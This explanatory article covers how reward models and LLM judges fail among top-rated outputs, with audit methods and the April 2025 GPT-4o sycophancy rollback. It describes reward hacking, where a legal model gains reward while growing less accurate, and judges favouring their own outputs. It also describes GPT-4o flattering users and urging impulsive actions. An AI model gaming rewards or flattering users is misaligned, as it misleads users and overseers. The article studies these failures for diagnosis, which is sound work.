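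*Verbalized Sampling* reports that in creative writing, asking for several answers with a probability for each made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The model can evidently still produce many answers that it rarely gives when asked for one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly distinguishes describing a distribution from sampling from it, and traces the failure to sample to post-training. A developer who sees one answer repeated 50 times therefore can't conclude that training has erased the alternatives.

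Rewording the prompt gives less certain gains. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for originality or told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers that a labeling model could assign to one idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest prompts. But the share of answers the labeling model couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, and the effective number of ideas didn't change significantly.

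## Tests of reward models among the highest-rated outputs

A reward can track quality well across all of a model's outputs but poorly among the few that training keeps. This is hard to check because restriction of range lowers the correlation between reward and quality among top-rated outputs, even for a sound reward.

Suppose a reward correlates 0.70 with quality across all outputs, and both follow a normal distribution. The formula for restriction of range then predicts these results for narrower and narrower groups, with quality in standard deviations above the average output:

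| Outputs examined | Correlation with quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0 |
| Top 10 percent by reward | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| Top 5 percent | 0.34 | 1.44 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.29 | 1.87 |

Every row describes the same reward, so a low correlation among the highest-rated outputs is not evidence of misspecification. Average quality is a better guide. If average quality stops rising as the reward rises, and has not reached its ceiling, the reward is less accurate at the top. If it falls, further selection makes the outputs worse.

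### Why developers overrate rewards and employers underrate tests

Employers tend to underrate a hiring test because they check it only on the people they hired. Developers, by contrast, usually check a reward model on a wide pool of good and bad answers to easy and hard prompts. A reward model can do well on such a pool and still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21 percent of the gain over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. If the scores and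 ratings were normally distributed, that share would equal the correlation within prompts, or 27 percent, so the weak correlation accounts for most of the shortfall from perfect choice.

The wide pool made the judge look better than it was because about three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores, and an even larger share of the variance in the ratings, came from differences between prompts. Differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

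Landesberg also found that GPT-5 chose better when it compared two answers directly than when it scored them separately. With separate scores, it used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. Direct comparison raised its share of the possible gain from choosing between them from 21 percent to 61 percent. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and direct comparison helped less consistently when GPT-5 chose among four answers.

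### How quality can fall while the reward rises

A reward can correlate strongly with quality and still give its highest score to a bad output. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible outputs. A good one with a quality of 0.9 and a fair one with a quality of 0.6 each appear 49 percent of the time. A bad one with a quality of 0.4 appears 2 percent of the time. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's outputs, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, but best-of-n gives these results:

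| Samples (n) | Average reward | Average quality | Bad output chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 | 99% |

This is over-optimization. Selecting by reward mostly picks the good output over the fair one when there are only a few samples, but when there are many, they nearly always include the bad output, which has the highest reward and is selected.

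The classic measurements come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then used the smaller models for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. True quality first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in quality closely followed

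best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at about 150 samples but would not return to its starting level until about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

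Larger reward models and more training labels raised quality and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 labeled pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak quality at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not over-optimize sooner. A KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Another model defined quality, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

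Gao and colleagues also show that ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the reward equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, average quality rises in a straight line with the reward. The slope is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. When the two variances are equal, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.71, and average quality rises by half a point for each extra point of reward. The reward therefore overstates the improvement, but more selection still helps. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

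How selection with an imperfect reward affects quality depends on which outputs the reward overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that quality can rise throughout, decline from the start, or rise and then decline, and that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them perfectly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, instead calls improvement followed by decline inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

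*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained in legal reasoning with GRPO. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, the model's average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 unseen questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a separate set of 320 questions, the fully trained model was 43 points less accurate than the original. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

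### Rare but enormous errors

The average quality of the highest-rated outputs depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the base model, can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. The model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and producing outputs that are no better on average.

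A model can raise its average reward while barely changing by producing a few outputs whose rewards contain enormous errors. Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so that one output in a billion has a reward above 1,000. If the model produces such outputs once in a hundred tries, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from the original model. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 tries, the average still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 and nearly all its outputs are the same as before.

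The outcome is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if quality itself also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can then raise average quality without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear sign of them. Scores from one of the models, Starling-7B, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 chatbot texts. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that would earn extreme rewards found only strings with modest rewards.

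These results seem to conflict with the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reward errors are not independent of quality, so the outputs with the most inflated rewards tend to be bad. Even normally distributed errors can do damage when they depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed and reward errors occur only on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. If those errors are large enough, the highest scores go almost entirely to these outputs, so even the strictest selection can't keep average quality more than one standard deviation above the mean.

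### Telling great answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among high-reward outputs dominate the result of reinforcement learning. They score each output's quality and reward from 0 to 1 by the share of outputs it beats, and assume that reward depends only on quality. Training with a KL penalty of strength β weights each output by e^(reward/β). At β = 0.1, 63 percent of the trained model's outputs come from the top tenth by reward, so errors among lower-reward outputs have little effect.

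Under these assumptions, if a reward reverses the order of the best tenth of outputs, average quality never gets above 0.93, and it falls back toward 0.90 as the KL penalty approaches zero. If the reward reverses the order of the best half, the strongest training produces outputs of median quality, which is no improvement. Confusing great answers with good ones therefore limits the gain from training. Quality ends up below where it started only if the reward gives top scores to outputs that are worse than average, like the rare bad output in the three-output example.

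The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model checked answers against them. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 refine the rubrics by looking for differences between two answers to the same prompt. These were either good answers from a weaker model or great answers from a stronger one. The table shows how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, and how often a model trained with those rubrics on medical prompts beat a reference model.

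| Rubrics | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weaker answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

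The drop from 66 to 40 percent in the top row doesn't show a fault. Strong answers are probably closer together in quality, so restriction of range alone would lower agreement. The researchers also counted ties as wrong, so a score below 50 percent can still be better than guessing.

The changes down the columns are better evidence. Great pairs improved agreement on strong answers much more than good pairs did, and training with them produced better models. In longer training runs, models trained with the original rubrics or with a single refinement peaked early and then declined rapidly. With four great, varied pairs, the decline came much later.

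GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates may partly reflect its preferences. But scores on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written criteria, also rose, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the last kind of rubric in the table.

### Why n samples test the top 1/n of scores

How far up the scale a reward has to be reliable depends on how hard the developer selects. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work this out for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at rank u, where u is the share of outputs for the same prompt that they beat on reward. The average quality of the output that best-of-n picks is then

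∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor nuⁿ⁻¹, the density of the highest of n random ranks, concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. The highest-scoring of n samples falls in the top 1/n of scores with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 68 percent for four samples and approaches 63 percent for large n. Best-of-4 therefore tests the reward model mostly in the top quarter of scores, and best-of-1,000 mostly in the top thousandth.

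Gui and colleagues use the term "tail calibration" for the agreement between reward and quality at the upper end of Q. They prove that, as n grows, average quality can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises throughout, adding samples never lowers average quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, average quality also has at most one peak, and the developer should stop adding samples as soon as one more doesn't raise it.

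This matters a great deal for repeated rounds, which can add up to best-of-n with a very large n. Suppose the reward is wrong only about the top thousandth of the original model's outputs, and each new model exactly reproduces the outputs that best-of-4 kept:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Share of kept outputs from the faulty region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 6% |
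| 4 | 256 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64% |

The reward was flawed from the start, but a developer who checked it after the first round would almost certainly see no problem, because selection had not yet reached the outputs affected by the flaw.

Gui and colleagues also work out where average quality ends up for different kinds of error, assuming that quality has an upper limit:

| Errors in the reward | Average quality as n grows |
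|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises, then levels off below the best |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the average of all outputs |
| Normal, but larger at some levels of quality | Ends at the level where errors are largest |

An extremely high score can come from high quality or from a large error. High quality is the better explanation if errors are normally distributed, because slightly larger errors are then much less likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, a slightly larger error is almost as likely, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. If errors are largest among the worst outputs, those outputs eventually get the highest scores, and selecting by score does worse than picking at random.

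A reward model can rank most pairs of outputs correctly and still favor worse outputs when there are more samples to choose from. In one simulation, the reward model made larger errors on low-quality outputs but ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. The average quality of the top-rated output peaked at 32 samples and was 0.6 standard deviations lower at 512.

### How often real reward models fail at the top

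Gui and colleagues then examined public data in which four language models had each answered hundreds of questions 32 times. The questions covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Pairing 13 reward models with these five tasks gave 65 combinations to test.

In 59 of them, the top eighth of answers by reward were at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. Only one, the reward model Eurus-7B, clearly showed accuracy rising and then falling. Its choices were most accurate with two samples and 5.9 points less accurate with 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell from the start and was 8 to 17 points lower with 32 samples than with one. For the other two, the losses were too small to be certain.

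The six reward models that failed at the top of the scale also did badly overall. They ranked pairs of programs with accuracies between 39 and 54 percent, which is about chance level or worse. An ordinary test of ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on n would help almost as well as a test of the top scores did. The theory shows that a reward model can look good overall and still fail at the top, but this data contains no example of that.

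Kwa and colleagues found that scores were roughly normally distributed in some reward models, including Starling-7B. Starling-7B's failure in programming supports their view that errors can do damage even without heavy tails if the errors depend on the output's true quality. The spread of a reward model's highest scores also predicted failure poorly, so a developer needs labels of true quality to find this kind of fault.

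The highest-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the ones Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the ones it scored highest were 13 points less accurate than average. A reward that works for one model may therefore fail for another, or perhaps for a later version of the same model.

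In a separate test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None showed a clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When the researchers gave one of them, Tulu-3 8B, only the answer, accuracy peaked at four samples and fell 6 points by 256. The decline was no longer clear when they kept the usual format and replaced the question with a note that it was missing, so the answer-only format may have caused the decline.

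Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples and much smaller reward models, so the rarity of these declines doesn't contradict their results. Data with 32 answers per question can't show what would happen with 1,000, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of samples can rule out a later decline. Reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of training can optimize for reward much more strongly than best-of-32. The language models in the public data date from 2024, so the failure rate may differ for current ones.

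### Selection pooled across prompts

Some developers keep every output above a fixed reward threshold, as Gulcehre and colleagues did for translation. This means comparing scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change which answer is best for that prompt, but can decide whether any of its answers stay in the training set. An employer has the same problem when interviewers differ in strictness. Each may rank applicants correctly, but a single cutoff favors those who had a lenient interviewer.

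Reward models usually train only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which leaves this offset unconstrained. Common benchmarks also compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't detect a bad offset.

To see whether the offsets contained useful information, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 percent of answers with the highest rewards. The answers selected using six open reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points because the selection now included fewer answers from prompts with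 good answers and more from prompts with worse ones. They found the same effect when they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges.

They also trained small reward models with and without information about the average rating for each prompt. The models without it were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1 versus 75.3 percent at the larger size), but the answers they selected were rated 0.12 points lower. Landesberg's judge had the opposite problem, since it looked good across prompts but chose poorly among answers to the same prompt. A developer therefore has to test a reward on the kind of selection it will be used for.

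An offset is not always informative. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the reward models' scores. A fixed threshold would then discard some prompts for reasons largely unrelated to rated quality. That could narrow the range of topics in the training set even if the answers to each remaining prompt stayed varied. How much this affects a trained model is not yet clear. In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models trained on data selected with and without the offsets.

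### An audit with two samples

A developer can check for these problems by collecting independent quality labels for two samples of outputs. The first is drawn at random from everything the model produced, and the second only from outputs with rewards high enough to be selected. For best-of-100, those are roughly the top 1 percent for each prompt. For a fixed threshold, they are all the outputs above it, whatever the prompt.

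The random sample measures average quality without selection and the reward's overall correlation with quality. It provides very little information about the highest-scored outputs, because 200 random outputs will include only about two from the top 1 percent. The top-scored sample shows what the developer would be training on. Reward and quality will be only weakly correlated within this sample in any case, so its average quality is the more useful figure.

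If the overall correlation is 0.70, the top 1 percent should be about 1.87 standard deviations better than average. An average of 1.0 standard deviations would mean the reward still helps but is less accurate at the top, or that quality is close to its ceiling. An average below that of the random sample would mean selection is harmful. Labeling a third group, such as outputs between the 90th and 95th percentiles, shows whether quality is still rising. For answers that are either right or wrong, 200 labels per group give only a rough result, because a 10-point difference between two groups is about two standard errors.

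The labels have to come from something other than the reward. If human labels are too expensive, another model can do most of the judging, but its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it does so. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge which accepts most answers looks accurate whenever most answers are right. The paper recommends using human labels to estimate two rates: the share of right answers the judge accepts, s, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, a. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the share that is really right is

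(q − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones in the random sample, and 80 percent of all answers in the top-scored sample. The formula then gives an estimate of 80 percent for the share of top-scored answers that are right. But wrong answers with high rewards may be unusually polished, so the judge may accept more of them. If it accepts half, the true share is 67 percent. The developer therefore needs human labels for some wrong answers from the top-scored sample.

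The reward model needs a new audit before each round of training, because each round reaches higher scores on the original scale and the new model may produce kinds of output that the old one almost never did. Each audit should use newly labeled, top-scored outputs from the current model.

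## Studies of judges who rate their own choices

An audit of a reward can go wrong if the judge who supplies the labels helped make the original selection or shares the reward's mistakes. A measure of success is self-referential when it depends on the selector, or on the selection it is supposed to check. This can happen in three ways:

- The judge made the selection, like a manager who rates the people they hired.
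- The judge resembles what it judges, like a language model that grades text from its own family of models.
- The judge learned only from cases that earlier selection let through, like a reward model whose training data come only from the latest round.

### Managers who rate the people they hired

In 1950 Brogden and Taylor wrote in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but had put little systematic effort into the criterion, the measure of job performance used to validate them. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) still uses an adapted version of their list of errors. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out relevant parts of performance and contaminated if it includes something irrelevant, such as a supervisor's opinion of the employee from before the employee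 started work.

Restriction of range makes a hiring method look worse than it is, but contamination can make it look better. Suppose interview scores correlate 0.30 with real performance, and each extra standard deviation of interview score also adds 0.3 standard deviations to the supervisor's rating, regardless of how well the employee works. The interview then correlates 0.53 with the ratings. Even an interview unrelated to performance would correlate 0.29 with them. If supervisors instead gave everyone they hired the same undeserved boost in their ratings, the correlation among those hires wouldn't change, but the group would look better than it is.

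*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1988 study by Schoorman, who looked for this bias in a large public-sector organization. Supervisors rated employees they had no part in hiring, employees they had helped hire and wanted, and employees they had helped hire despite disagreeing with the decision. They rated the employees they had wanted higher than those they had no part in hiring, and rated the ones they hadn't wanted lower, though by a smaller margin. But the study had no outside measure of performance, so the supervisors may have been right about whom to hire.

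Angelovski and colleagues added that outside measure in a laboratory experiment with 384 students. Each manager read six candidates' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire and recommended one. The manager ended up with three employees: the recommended candidate, one of the candidates they had passed over, and someone already assigned to them. The employees answered two open questions about a business case, and the manager graded the answers from 0 to 100, knowing who had written each one. These grades decided how the three employees split 36 euros. Three outside graders marked the same answers without knowing anything about the writers. The average grades from the 30 managers in the basic version were:

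| Employee | Outside graders | Manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the manager | 56.0 | 72.0 | +16.0 |
| Passed over by the manager | 56.2 | 62.3 | +6.1 |
| Already assigned | 59.9 | 65.0 | +5.1 |

Managers graded everyone generously, but they were about ten points more generous to the person they had picked. According to the outside graders, the recommended employees did no better than those the managers had passed over. An employer who relied on the managers' grades would have concluded that the managers' choices had raised performance by about ten points.

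Colleagues also rated the manager's choices higher. The employees who were already assigned had no part in the hiring, but they knew whom the manager had chosen. They gave the recommended employees an average rating of 67.1 and the passed-over employees 53.1.

Incentives changed the bias but did not remove it. When managers' pay depended on the outside graders' marks for their employees, they no longer significantly favored the person they had recommended, but there was weak evidence that they marked down the person they had passed over. They still rated the recommended employee 9.5 points higher than the other, while the outside graders' marks differed by only 2.1 points. Angelovski and colleagues report some form of bias in all four versions of the experiment, including one that paid managers for agreeing with the outside graders.

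Most other experiments had similar results. Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, had 210 participants choose one of two candidates for a sales job and later rate someone's performance. Participants overrated the candidate they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected. *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation* (2020) found that managers gave higher ratings to employees whose promotion they had supported than to those whose promotion they had opposed. But Morrison's (2013) master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making*, found little support for its hypotheses about such biases in a hiring simulation with 170 participants. The bias seems real, but its size and direction depend on the setting.

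### Models that grade their own answers

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to each prompt and grades them itself. DPO then trains the model on pairs of higher- and lower-graded answers, and the trained model writes and grades the next round. Yuan and colleagues reported that the model got better at both answering and grading over three rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, cite a related method that repeatedly retrained a judge on machine-generated preferences and raised its score on RewardBench, a test for reward models.

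Such gains are possible because a model can often recognize mistakes it sometimes makes. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, for instance, a small Qwen3 model got better at programming after training on answers that passed its own checks. Mistakes the model can't recognize are harder to remove.

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, makes a careless slip 30 percent of the time and follows a misconception the other 10 percent. As a judge, it approves 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the slips, but it approves 90 percent of the answers based on the misconception, because it has the same misconception when it grades. If each new model exactly reproduces the approved answers and the judge's habits don't change, the results are:

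| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge approves | Wrong answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 66% | 30% |
| 1 | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Training helps a great deal in the first round and then stalls. By the third round, almost every remaining error comes from the misconception, which has grown from 10 to 14 percent of all answers. In a test at the start, the judge would have caught 70 percent of wrong answers. By the end it catches about 10 percent, although it hasn't changed.

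Training a model on its own ratings could also narrow it faster than using a fixed judge. Suppose the judge favors text to which its original model assigns high probability, much as human raters seem to favor typical text, and this preference turns odds of 4 to 1 between two equally good answers into 16 to 1 in one round. If the judge keeps its original preferences, each round multiplies the odds by 4, and they reach 256 to 1 after three rounds. If its preferences follow the newly trained model, each round squares the odds, and they reach 65,536 to 1 after three rounds.

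### Training on the majority answer

A model can also train itself without grading anything. It answers each problem several times, and the developer treats the most common final answer as correct. Success is then measured by agreement, which training on the majority answer raises whether or not it is right.

Suppose a problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The developer trains on the majority answer from each set of five samples, and each new model gives the two answers in exactly the same proportions as those majority answers. The table follows two problems, one that the model initially gets right 60 percent of the time and one that it initially gets right 40 percent of the time. The last column shows the chance that two of the model's answers to a problem agree, which is the same for both problems.

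| Rounds | Right on the easier problem | Right on the harder problem | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Average accuracy over the two problems stays at 50 percent, while agreement rises to nearly 100 percent. The method does better when wrong answers are scattered, since a right answer with 40 percent of the votes beats five wrong ones with 12 percent each. It also raises average accuracy if the model's majority answer is right on most problems at the start. But the gains end once the model always gives the same answer to each problem, and repeated sampling can then no longer reveal which problems it gets wrong.

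### Do language models prefer their own text?

Developers often use one model to judge another, so a judge's preference for its own text, or for text from related models, could distort both training and evaluation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. When an output failed a criterion, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it. They divided each judge's error rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

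| Judge | Following instructions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 |

For programming, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. For instruction following, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two of them.

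GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of programs, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. A judge that passes only 0.5 percent of other models' failures and 10 percent of its own would have the same ratio. GPT-5 also probably misunderstands the problems it gets wrong, while weaker models fail on easy problems where it can spot the mistake. Pombal and colleagues say the preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio is not adjusted for it.

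Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate self-preference from this kind of confusion. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that one. If the judge is only confused by the question, it should vote for either bad answer about equally often, so they count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

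The table shows their results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

| Size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

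By the simple measure, the smallest model is the most biased, but its 49.8 percent is about what random choice would give. Once Roytburg and colleagues account for confusion, only the larger models show clear self-preference. Part of that preference may still reflect a difference in quality. The replacement answers also lost to the rival, but they may have been worse than the larger models' own answers, and three other language models decided which answer was worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which supplied these data, found that a judge's post-training data and the style of the answers both affect self-preference.

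Across nine datasets and 16 models, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant after this correction. Roytburg and colleagues also give a figure of 89.6 percent. In their introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that uncertainty explains, but in their abstract it seems to refer to the findings that stayed significant. The individual results are safer to rely on, and they show that simple measures greatly exaggerate self-preference but that some of it remains after the correction.

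A judge's belief about who made a selection also affects its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removes clues from writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When selections of matched quality were labeled, the judges raised the scores of those labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another's, even when the labels were false. The managers in the laboratory experiment also knew whose work they were grading, so hiding authorship is a sensible precaution in both settings.

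Hiding authorship won't remove a misconception that the writer and judge share, though. To rank competing models fairly, a developer needs to know whether a judge favors its own text or is confused by hard questions. The distinction matters less in self-training, because a wrong answer that the judge approves goes into the training data either way. A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor both their own outputs and those of models that function similarly.

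Using several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different model families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The quality of the judges contributed more than the variety of families. The remaining bias can matter where no program can check the answers. On a medical test with subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

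### Fresh labels from an outside judge

The reward in a loop can also become more accurate if someone outside the loop keeps correcting it. Wolf and colleagues tested this with iterated RLHF. In each round, developers collect new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the language model against it again.

The experiment used a language model with 410 million parameters and a reward model with 70 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions. Because it also provided the final measure of quality, the experiment can show whether the small reward model came to agree with the large one, but it can't detect faults in the large one.

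In the first round, quality collapsed when training moved the language model too far from its starting point. The large model's scores turned negative at a KL divergence above roughly 200. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even that far from the starting point when each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between the two reward models' scores also shrank. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimization remained after the fourth.

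Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Sampling from all rounds, while keeping the total constant, worked slightly better than using only the latest round's labels. Pooling therefore probably worked best mainly because it had more data, with four times as many labels as the other two methods by the fourth round.

A reward model trained on only the latest labels is close to a judge that has learned only from what earlier selection let through. Even so, using only the latest labels clearly beat a single round of RLHF with the same number of labels, which suggests that it matters where the labels come from. The first reward model's training data contained only the original model's answers, while the data for later ones also included the kinds of answers that training against a reward produces. Learning only from selected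 outputs did not hide the fault here, because an outside judge said which of those outputs were better.

Better labels did not always correct a model that had already over-optimized its reward. When Wolf and colleagues used sampled labels and continued training from the previous round's model instead of restarting, the model over-optimized again in the second round, and its average quality score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, which left the model with too little variety to improve, even with a better reward. Mixing the previous model's weights with those from earlier in training worked better but did not fix the worst runs.

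All these models were tiny by current standards. A larger reward model, with 160 million parameters, raised quality and made some alternatives almost as good as pooling, so the ranking of methods may differ in large systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

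The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers.

| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
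|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Approval and usage didn't show whether the model was being sycophantic |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | They didn't identify it as sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval |

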